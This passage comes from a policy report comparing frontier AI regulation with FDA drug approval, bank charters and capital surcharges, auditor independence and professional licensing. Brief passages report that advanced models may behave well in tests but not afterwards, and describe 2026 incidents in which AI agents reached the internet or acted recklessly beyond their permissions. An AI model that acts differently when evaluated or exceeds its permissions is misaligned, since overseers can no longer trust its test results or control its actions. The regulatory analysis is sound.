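Policy experts gave such estimates an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay republished by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One good reason for caution is that Peltzman compared the years before and after the law, so his estimate may include the effects of other changes in the early 1960s, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. Another is that the value of doctors' confidence in the drugs they prescribe is hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell note that European regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA but later moved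 towards its standards, and that many observers now consider them stricter. This doesn't prove that the American rules did more good than harm, but it suggests that other governments saw value in them.

The pandemic provides more recent evidence that delaying approval does harm. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on drug regulation, credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with "unprecedented net benefits". That is a strong argument for faster approval in an emergency, but a weaker one for ordinary drugs.

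Other critics think the FDA is too lenient. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, in the words of the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). This saves time because a tumour may shrink years before anyone can tell whether patients live longer. Sometimes the predicted benefit is later confirmed. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and whose effect on deaths later showed up in national statistics. But a surrogate can mislead, and patients then depend on follow-up studies that companies often leave unfinished. Prasad and Makary also concede that numerous drugs the FDA approved under the two-trial standard later turned out to be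 unsafe or ineffective.

### A worked example of the two errors

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate how strict a trial should be for different diseases. On a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, they put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient. The harm from withholding an effective drug is 0.71 per patient with pancreatic cancer, but only 0.05 per patient with prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

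Suppose a new drug is equally likely to be useless or good. A conventional trial has a 2.5% chance of passing the drug if it is useless and a 20% chance of failing it if it is good. A trial with the same number of patients but a lower pass mark could have a 27.9% chance of the first error and a 1.3% chance of the second.

For 1,000 patients with pancreatic cancer, the strict pass mark leads to an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.07 = 1.75 if the drug is useless, and 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.71 = 142 if it is good. The average of the two is 71.9. The table gives the results for both diseases.

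| Expected loss per 1,000 patients | Strict pass mark | Lenient pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 71.9 | 14.4 |
| Prostate cancer | 5.9 | 10.1 |

The lenient pass mark is much better for pancreatic cancer and worse for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo's fuller model also sets the number of patients and includes the harm done during the trial. It puts the optimal chance of passing a useless drug at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore too strict for the first two diseases and too lax for prostate cancer.

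These results assume that half of the drugs in trials work. The FDA's figures suggest worse odds, with only 25–30% of drugs getting through phase 3, and worse odds favour a stricter pass mark. The FDA's 2026 draft moves in this direction. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency may now want stronger statistical evidence for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and accept weaker evidence for one with strong support from elsewhere.

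An AI regulator would face the same trade-off between blocking a useful model and approving a dangerous one, but it would have no data comparable to the national health statistics that Montazerhodjat and Lo took their figures from.

### The case for and against an FDA for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Supporters like the incentive such a system creates. Large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug until it is approved.

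Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that it works in medicine because each strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results for its decision, and companies test more than they otherwise would because they need the regulator's approval. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers would have a similar motive because their models quickly become obsolete.

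In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI models. He argues that the largest companies would gain influence over an agency with a veto, and that politicians could use the agency to punish developers they dislike. The risk of political punishment is greater for AI than for drugs because models produce speech. Yet he prefers an FDA-style process to the US government's informal vetting of models in 2026, because the FDA must give technical reasons for its decisions and companies can challenge them.

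Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for an AI approval system exist yet, though they do not reject the idea. One difficulty is deciding what the regulator has approved. A molecule stays the same after approval, so the experiences of thousands of patients all count as evidence about the same product. But a developer or customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter the risk. If every change needed approval, the regulator would soon have more applications than it could handle, but if none did, its approval might apply to a product that no longer existed. ControlAI proposes a separate licence for each application of a model, with automatic approval for those that closely resemble existing ones and add no significant capabilities, though somebody would still have to judge which changes are significant.

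### What would count as a trial, an endpoint and a dose

A staged release is probably the closest thing to a clinical trial. A developer could first test a model in a sealed environment, then give it to a small group of vetted users, and then to a larger group under close monitoring. To measure the risk of misuse, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how well the two groups do on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. Unlike a drug trial, a staged release could injure people who never agreed to take part.

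Endpoints are a harder problem. A regulator can't wait to observe the outcomes that matter most, such as a deadly epidemic or a failure of the power grid, so it would have to rely on surrogates, such as a model's score in hacking exercises. Doctors can check a surrogate against what later happens to patients, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a test score against. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and how to measure it, while AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

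The equivalent of a dose for a model would be the conditions it runs under: how much computing it may use for each answer, how many copies work at once, and whether they have passwords or access to the internet. A model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous as a thousand agents working together. A label could set limits on each of these conditions, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could enforce them. Nobody could enforce them once the developer had published the model's weights, since anyone could then run it as they liked.

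### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

A drug trial predicts how later patients will respond because their bodies resemble those of the volunteers, and because the drug acts the same whether or not it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead an advanced model to behave well during tests but not afterwards. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which would make its score meaningless.

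Testing before release has a mixed record so far. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of the recklessness its models showed in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's tests did find a problem in time. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), the company held back its newest model that autumn because it doubted the model would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes frontier AI as exposing the limits of current testing. A regulator could reasonably reject a model that fails its tests, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

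Tests can miss rare failures in both fields. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, which is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. A model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so even a one-in-a-million failure could occur daily. AI testers have some advantages, since they can repeat a test thousands of times from the same starting point and examine the model's internal workings. Carpenter and Ezell see promise in examining models this way, though when they wrote, researchers had mostly done so with small models.

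### When the danger comes before the sale

An unreleased drug that fails its trials usually harms nobody, but thieves can copy an unreleased AI model, and the model can do damage during a test, as in the Hugging Face incident. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, for certain later changes to a model, or for operating a large data centre.

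ControlAI proposes requiring approval before training, when there would not yet be a model to test. A developer would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill, and would have to submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the model down. A cloud company or data centre with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second would also need a licence.

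Another precedent is the FDA's permission for human trials, which a company needs after it has made a drug but before any person takes it. By analogy, a developer could train a model but would need permission before running it as an agent with internet access, even inside the company. A 30-day review, like the FDA's, would be practical for models that developers replace every year or two, but five to seven years of trials would not. The regulator would also need a power like the clinical hold to stop tests at the first sign of trouble, such as the early warnings at OpenAI.

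Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the rules on drugs. Carpenter and Ezell note that insurers help police the drug market, because they generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers. A developer that uses a model internally needs no insurer and no customers, so it loses much less if the regulator refuses approval. Cloud companies could perhaps take over part of the insurers' role by reporting large computing jobs, as Belfield proposes.

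Drug approval developed slowly. A 1906 law let the US government inspect and remove drugs only after they had gone on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with regulators learning what to test for from registration and incident reports. *Certified Safe* (2024), which is more favourable to approval, also lists measures that governments should pursue before they apply it to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell admit that if governments wait to require approval, the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent them, and might be impossible to undo.

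## Banks: charters, capital surcharges and pressure on outside jurisdictions

Governments control banks through a combination of licences, capital requirements and international standards. A bank needs a licence, known as a charter, before it may take deposits. The largest banks must hold extra capital, and the amount rises with the damage their failure would do. Regulators from different countries agree on common standards and press other countries to follow them.

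A charter covers a whole company, so a bank can change its products without seeking approval for each one. Chartering AI developers would avoid the difficulty of applying drug-style approval to models that keep changing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly. He prefers rules for the company, which could also cover models it uses only internally.

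### Charters, examiners and stress tests

In the United States, the founders of a bank apply for a charter from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency. They have to present a business plan, name competent managers and raise enough capital. Capital is money that shareholders have put in or that the bank has kept from its profits. The bank never has to repay it, so it can absorb losses that would otherwise fall on depositors and other lenders. Nearly every bank also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which does its own review.

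The authorities can close a bank that is insolvent or dangerously run. The FDIC then takes control and usually sells the business to another bank, often over a weekend, so that insured customers can still get their money. Regulators can therefore credibly threaten to withdraw a bank's charter. A government that withdrew a frontier developer's licence would have no equivalent of the FDIC to take over the business, and it might hesitate to switch off models that hospitals and companies use every day.

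Regulators also have milder penalties, and some countries hold individual bank managers personally accountable. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo in 2018 from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. The cap lasted until 2025. A similar order could stop an AI developer from adding computing power until it fixed its security, while letting it continue to serve existing customers.

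Teams of government examiners work all year at the largest banks, reading internal reports and questioning managers. They can demand corrections before anything goes wrong. An examiner at OpenAI in May 2026 might have learned that its agents were reaching the internet, but examiners also have to act on what they learn. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and California closed the bank the next morning. The Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

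The Fed also runs stress tests on large banks. It invents a severe recession, with set paths for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and calculates how much capital each bank would lose. Banks with larger projected losses must hold more capital in normal times. The biggest banks passed in 2026, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to invite public comment on its stress-test scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) said this would make the test more accountable and the resulting requirements less volatile. But banks may prepare for the announced recession and neglect others. AI developers who knew a regulator's test questions could likewise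 prepare for those and neglect other risks, though secret tests would make it hard for a developer to challenge an unfair result.

### A charge that grows with the danger to others

A large bank that fails can bring down others that lent to it or hold the same assets. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, known as a surcharge.

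The surcharge depends on a score with five equally weighted categories: size, connections with other financial institutions, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, complexity, and cross-border business. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the US rules, describes the calculation. Most categories contain several indicators, such as the value of a bank's derivatives contracts. For each indicator, the bank divides its own amount by the total for a worldwide sample of about 75 large banks, then multiplies by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. The score is the sum of these results. A bank with 3% of the total for every indicator would score 0.03 × 10,000 = 300.

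A score of 130 or more puts a bank on the list. The table combines the score bands from the US version of the formula with the 2026 list reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
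| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets needs $15 billion of extra capital at a score of 329 and $20 billion at 330. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5 percentage points more per year than borrowed money, the additional $5 billion raises its funding costs by $250 million a year. A bank that falls short keeps its charter but faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

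The surcharge resembles a Pigouvian tax because it rises with the harm that a bank's failure would do to others. When the Fed set its version in 2015, it reasoned that a bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as another's should be half as likely to fail. Unlike a tax, the surcharge raises no revenue, because the capital stays in the bank, where it makes failure less likely. A government could require AI developers to hold reserves or insurance that grew with a similar score, which would discourage dangerous growth. But a reserve would do less than bank capital to prevent the harm itself, because money can't stop an AI agent from breaking into a server, only compensate the victims afterwards.

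The eight US banks on the list also calculate a second score, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. The second formula uses a measure of short-term borrowing from financial markets in place of the category for hard-to-replace services. For the other categories, it multiplies dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with a world total, so inflation and economic growth raise the score. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined second score rose by 18%, while their first fell by 3%. The Fed has proposed dividing most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjusting all of them each year for US economic growth.

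A fixed compute threshold for AI has the same flaw, because more models cross it as the technology improves. A regulator could instead score developers by their share of the world's AI computing, which would keep the rule focused on the largest few. But a company could then escape the rule because its rivals had grown, even if its own models were as dangerous as before.

Any such formula attracts lobbying. The current US measure divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank with more of these assets scores lower for the same borrowing. The Fed wants to stop dividing by these assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The number of frontier AI developers is similarly small, and each would know which part of a formula raised its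 own costs or its rivals'.

### Shrinking before the reporting date

Much of a bank's score depends on its position on a single day at the end of the year. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2025), for example, uses data from the end of 2024. A bank near the edge of a bucket can therefore save money by briefly cutting its activity, a practice known as window dressing.

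Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, compared global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) with other banks around the world. At year-end, G-SIBs cut the activities that count towards their scores by about twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks that were close to a threshold or had high surcharges. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that the cuts lowered banks' surcharges, and that banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust made larger cuts. They warn that this window dressing may distort the ranking of banks. Because the international score is a share of a total, a bank that shrinks also raises the scores of those that don't.

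Banks have other reasons to cut back in December, since unlisted banks do it too. The Financial Services Forum represents the largest US banks. Its paper *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examines US data for 2018–2023 and concludes that there is no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that the Forum's members systematically cut back to lower their scores. That is a demanding standard of proof, and the Federal Reserve has observed that banks' second scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end, which seasonal habits alone would not easily explain.

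As a remedy, the Fed proposes averaging daily or monthly figures over the year and narrowing the second formula's bands. Each band would cover 20 points instead of 100 and add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge instead of 0.5. The bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then need $1 billion of extra capital when it moved up a band, rather than $5 billion.

Compute thresholds encourage similar behaviour. A developer can't undo past training, but it could stop just short of 10^26 FLOP and let the model use more computing for each answer instead. If a rule counted chips on a particular date, a developer that rents them could return some for a week. A yearly total would be harder to manipulate, and requirements that increased in small steps would reduce the benefit of stopping just below a threshold.

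### Standards without legal force

The surcharge is part of a set of international standards that no treaty makes binding. Central bank governors from the leading economies set up the Basel Committee in the 1970s to bring bank supervisors together. Its first accord, in 1988, set a minimum capital standard of 8% of risk-weighted assets. Each government decides whether to write the committee's standards into its own law. Many countries outside the committee have done so, partly because foreign regulators can restrict banks from countries with weak supervision, and partly because investors see compliance as a sign of soundness. The committee also grades its members' rules, and in October 2025 it announced a clearer grading system (Basel Committee, 2025).

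This pressure has less effect on the most powerful members. Basel III, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, is still not fully in force in the United States. A 2023 US plan would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16%. The federal banking agencies withdrew their 2023 proposals in March 2026 and issued new ones, according to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish its rules shortly, more than a decade after regulators had agreed the core standards, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

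The new proposals would cut the average US surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). Even 2.3% is more than the international formula requires of most of the eight banks. The United States is therefore stricter than the international standard on the surcharge, but it is years late in adopting other parts of Basel III.

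### The grey list and the black list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering, puts stronger pressure on countries that fall short of its standards. It evaluates each country's laws and how well they work. A country that has serious weaknesses but agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list". A country that does not cooperate goes on the "black list", and the FATF calls on other countries to apply closer checks and countermeasures to it. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries, including Pakistan, Panama and Morocco, and the black list had two, Iran and North Korea.

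Grey-listing puts pressure on a country without forbidding any transaction. Most of the pressure comes from private banks, which have to check customers in a listed country more carefully and may decide the business is no longer worth the cost. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

Several early studies found that grey-listing had little or no effect on the movement of money. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found a large effect. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences to control for, such as US interest rates and a country's economic growth. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. This figure is relative to quarterly GDP,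 so it is much smaller as a share of a year's output unless the fall persists. In their data, inflows fell sharply around the time of listing and then recovered.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, estimates a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation. In a country that produces $100 billion per quarter, inflows would fall by $7.6 billion on the IMF paper's estimate and by $1.3–2.6 billion on theirs.

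Lagarda and Verastegui also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing countries and on those most open to trade. They stress that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. They also cite a warning from other research about "superficial compliance", in which a developing country satisfies the evaluators on paper but still suffers the economic costs.

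### Certifying whole countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) adapted this approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of AI met international standards and leave the supervision of companies to national authorities.

Certification would matter because member states would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions of goods made using AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to earn its own certificate, so every new member would increase the pressure on those still outside. If a country let companies train frontier models without supervision, its manufacturers that used AI could lose their customers in every member state, and its developers could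 lose their supply of chips. Its government would have a reason to supervise the developers even if it cared little about the risks.

An advantage of this plan is that foreign inspectors would not need routine access to private data centres. But the import bans would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can test a toy for lead but cannot test whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The FATF can rely on the banks that handle international payments. The closest equivalents for AI are chip makers and cloud companies, so the export controls are more practical than the import bans.

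The plan would also put the least pressure on the United States and China, where the leading frontier AI developers are based, because either country could probably withstand a trade ban or use its influence to prevent one. Certification therefore looks better suited to stopping development from moving to smaller countries than to restraining these two.

Governments have not created the organisation, though the proposal still appears in research such as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it compared addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but their rules differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose AI their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. A certifier would have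 to decide whether very different laws gave equal protection. The Basel Committee's graders have an easier task because they compare each country's rules with a single detailed standard.

### Auditors paid by those they judge

Financial regulation also relies on private firms to check other companies, and the companies being checked usually pay them. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, hid debts in separate partnerships while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting, and Andersen risked losing both if it objected too strongly.

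Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and makes the partner in charge hand over the work after five years. Independent board members, rather than executives, must hire the auditor. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies fund most of its budget through compulsory fees, so they can't reward a lenient inspector. In 2024 the board's inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits for their apparent risk, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

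Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. A company that sells bonds pays an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and can go to a competitor if it expects a better rating there. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. The agencies' models had underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict was only part of the problem. Regulators had also made good ratings more valuable by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Congress later told regulators to stop relying on ratings in this way and set up an office to inspect the agencies, but sellers of bonds still usually choose and pay them.

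Changing who pays can make auditors more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

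Ball's plan for AI has some of the features that caused trouble in finance. Governments would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. But a developer might choose the most lenient body, and legal protection would make its certificate valuable even if its checks were poor. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, along with government oversight of the certifiers. US bills of 2026 also give a role to private auditors, called independent verification organisations.

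*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) identifies two common ways certification fails. A company may display the certificate without really changing its practices, or it may follow the rules without achieving their purpose. The methods used in Gujarat would help mainly with the first problem. A government could charge all frontier developers a levy, use the money to pay auditors, assign the auditors itself and repeat a sample of their tests. These steps would not help if the tests measured the wrong thing.

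AI auditors would also have very few clients. Andersen had thousands and still gave in to one, whereas an AI auditor might get a fifth of its income from a single developer. The threat of withdrawing an auditor's licence would also be weak if only two or three firms could do the work. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. In 2005 prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought this was partly to avoid reducing the number to three.

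## Licences for individual developers

Doctors, airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators need personal licences, whatever licence their employer holds. A regulator that would hesitate to shut down a bank or a frontier AI company can revoke one person's licence while the business carries on. A personal licence can also help an employee refuse a dangerous order, because obeying it might end their career.

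### How a reactor operator qualifies

About 3,600 people hold active licences to operate US power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*. Only they and supervised trainees may work the controls. An applicant first needs an employer, which provides the training and certifies that it needs another operator. The applicant must also pass a medical examination and carry out at least five significant control operations on the reactor or a simulator of its control room.

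The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes a written examination of 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%. Candidates also walk through the plant with an examiner and take a test in the simulator. Those who want to supervise other operators answer another 25 questions and take a harder operating test. In recent years about 90% of ordinary candidates have passed, according to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, probably because plants put forward only people they have already trained.

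A nuclear plant operator's licence lasts six years, covers a single plant and ends when the operator leaves the job. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* require operators to work at least five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. All operators take an operating test every year, and a written examination and a medical check about every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke a licence for a false statement, a wilful violation, drug use or any conduct it considers a hazard.

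These licences have not always ensured competence. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread the signs of a coolant leak and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. The NRC's *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)* records that a presidential commission called their training "greatly deficient" and the NRC's own standards "shallow". The NRC then raised the pass mark from 70% and later made simulator training compulsory. In 1989 it decided against requiring senior operators to have a university degree, after strong opposition and evidence that plant owners were already encouraging operators to study.

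In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. The industry's own inspectors had criticised the plant's managers for years. After the shutdown, the company's board replaced its president and chairman. In 1994 the NRC dropped its requirement to test every operator itself before renewing a licence. It focused instead on the plants' training programmes, because many failures had started there.

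### Named managers in British finance

Britain created its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had found it hard to punish bank executives for failures that several committees had overseen. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

A regulator must approve each senior manager in advance, and a written statement lists that person's duties. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, one senior manager role covers any part of the business that no other approved manager is responsible for, so someone is responsible for every activity. The firm itself certifies each year that less senior staff who could seriously harm customers or the firm, such as investment advisers, are fit for their jobs. Basic rules of conduct apply to almost everyone.

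When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the violation. In 2018, for example, TSB bank moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run the system.

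There have been few such cases, so it is hard to tell how much the regime has changed behaviour. British regulators have also concluded that parts of it became too administrative, according to VinciWorks' *What's changing in SMCR?* In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and another regulator announced simpler rules, including fewer overlapping certificates. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out plans to go further by removing the certification of junior staff from primary legislation, which would let regulators design a lighter system, and by reducing the number of senior roles in the regime. Parliament would have to change the law first. Both the government and the regulators want to keep senior managers personally accountable.

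### The proposal to license AI engineers

People have argued for decades about whether software engineers should need licences, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. American engineering boards introduced a national licensing examination for software engineers in 2013. Few software jobs required the licence, and the boards dropped the examination after only 81 people had taken it.

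In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. A witness mentioned the article at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

A federal board would issue the licences. Training a model would count as AI engineering, and the board would decide whether other tasks, such as collecting data or testing, also count. Practising engineers could hold half the seats, so that they could not run the board in their own interest. Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source projects, just as a scientist who studies new treatments does not need a medical licence. This exemption is a serious gap for frontier AI, because the models involved in OpenAI's 2026 incident included research models that the company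 did not intend to release, and their engineers might not have needed licences.

Candidates would take accredited courses and prove their competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to include safety, security and ethics, which few now require. Once licensed, engineers would follow an ethical code and detailed technical guidelines. She would model the guidelines on the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which thousands of experts took six years to produce. Engineers might, for instance, have to check training data for bias and keep records of design decisions, as doctors keep notes on their patients. Colleagues or members of the public could report violations, and penalties would range from extra training to losing the licence.

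Injured people could also sue engineers for malpractice, even without a contract. The jury would have to judge the engineers by the accepted practice of their profession, as explained by expert witnesses, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless. Suppose an engineer trains a tumour-detection model on scans from one type of machine, and it misses a patient's tumour on a scan from another type. The patient would probably win if competent engineers always test on several types of machine. If respected engineers disagree about whether such tests are needed, the defendant would probably not be liable. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push their staff into taking risks.

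Large teams make it hard to decide who is at fault. Sharma points to the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that others had been responsible for the faulty part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers replied that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

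She also argues that a licence would help engineers resist their employers. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to neglect them. Similarly, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do it. A company can now replace an engineer who objects, but under a licensing system the replacement would have to obey the same rule. A voluntary pledge, such as the one that TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* proposes, lacks this advantage because the replacement could decline to take it. Even a compulsory code would help only where its rules were clear. If licensed engineers disagreed about whether a model was safe, the company could choose one who approved of it.

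### Effects on pay, entry and quality

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, so economists have plenty of evidence about the effects of licensing. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in a 2008 national survey that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without licences. Part of that difference may exist because more capable people obtain licences.

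To reduce this problem, Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%. After allowing for what customers will pay for better service, they still found an average net loss to workers and consumers. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17–27%.

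There is less evidence that licensing improves quality. A 2015 White House review reported that stricter licensing improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter rules in an online marketplace for home repairs were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with better customer ratings. However, ratings may not reflect hidden dangers, such as bad wiring.

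Early midwifery laws had a better result. US states and cities introduced these laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and D. Mark Anderson and colleagues used the differences in timing to estimate that requiring midwives to have licences reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. By then, medicine had reliable methods of preventing infection that an untrained midwife might not know.

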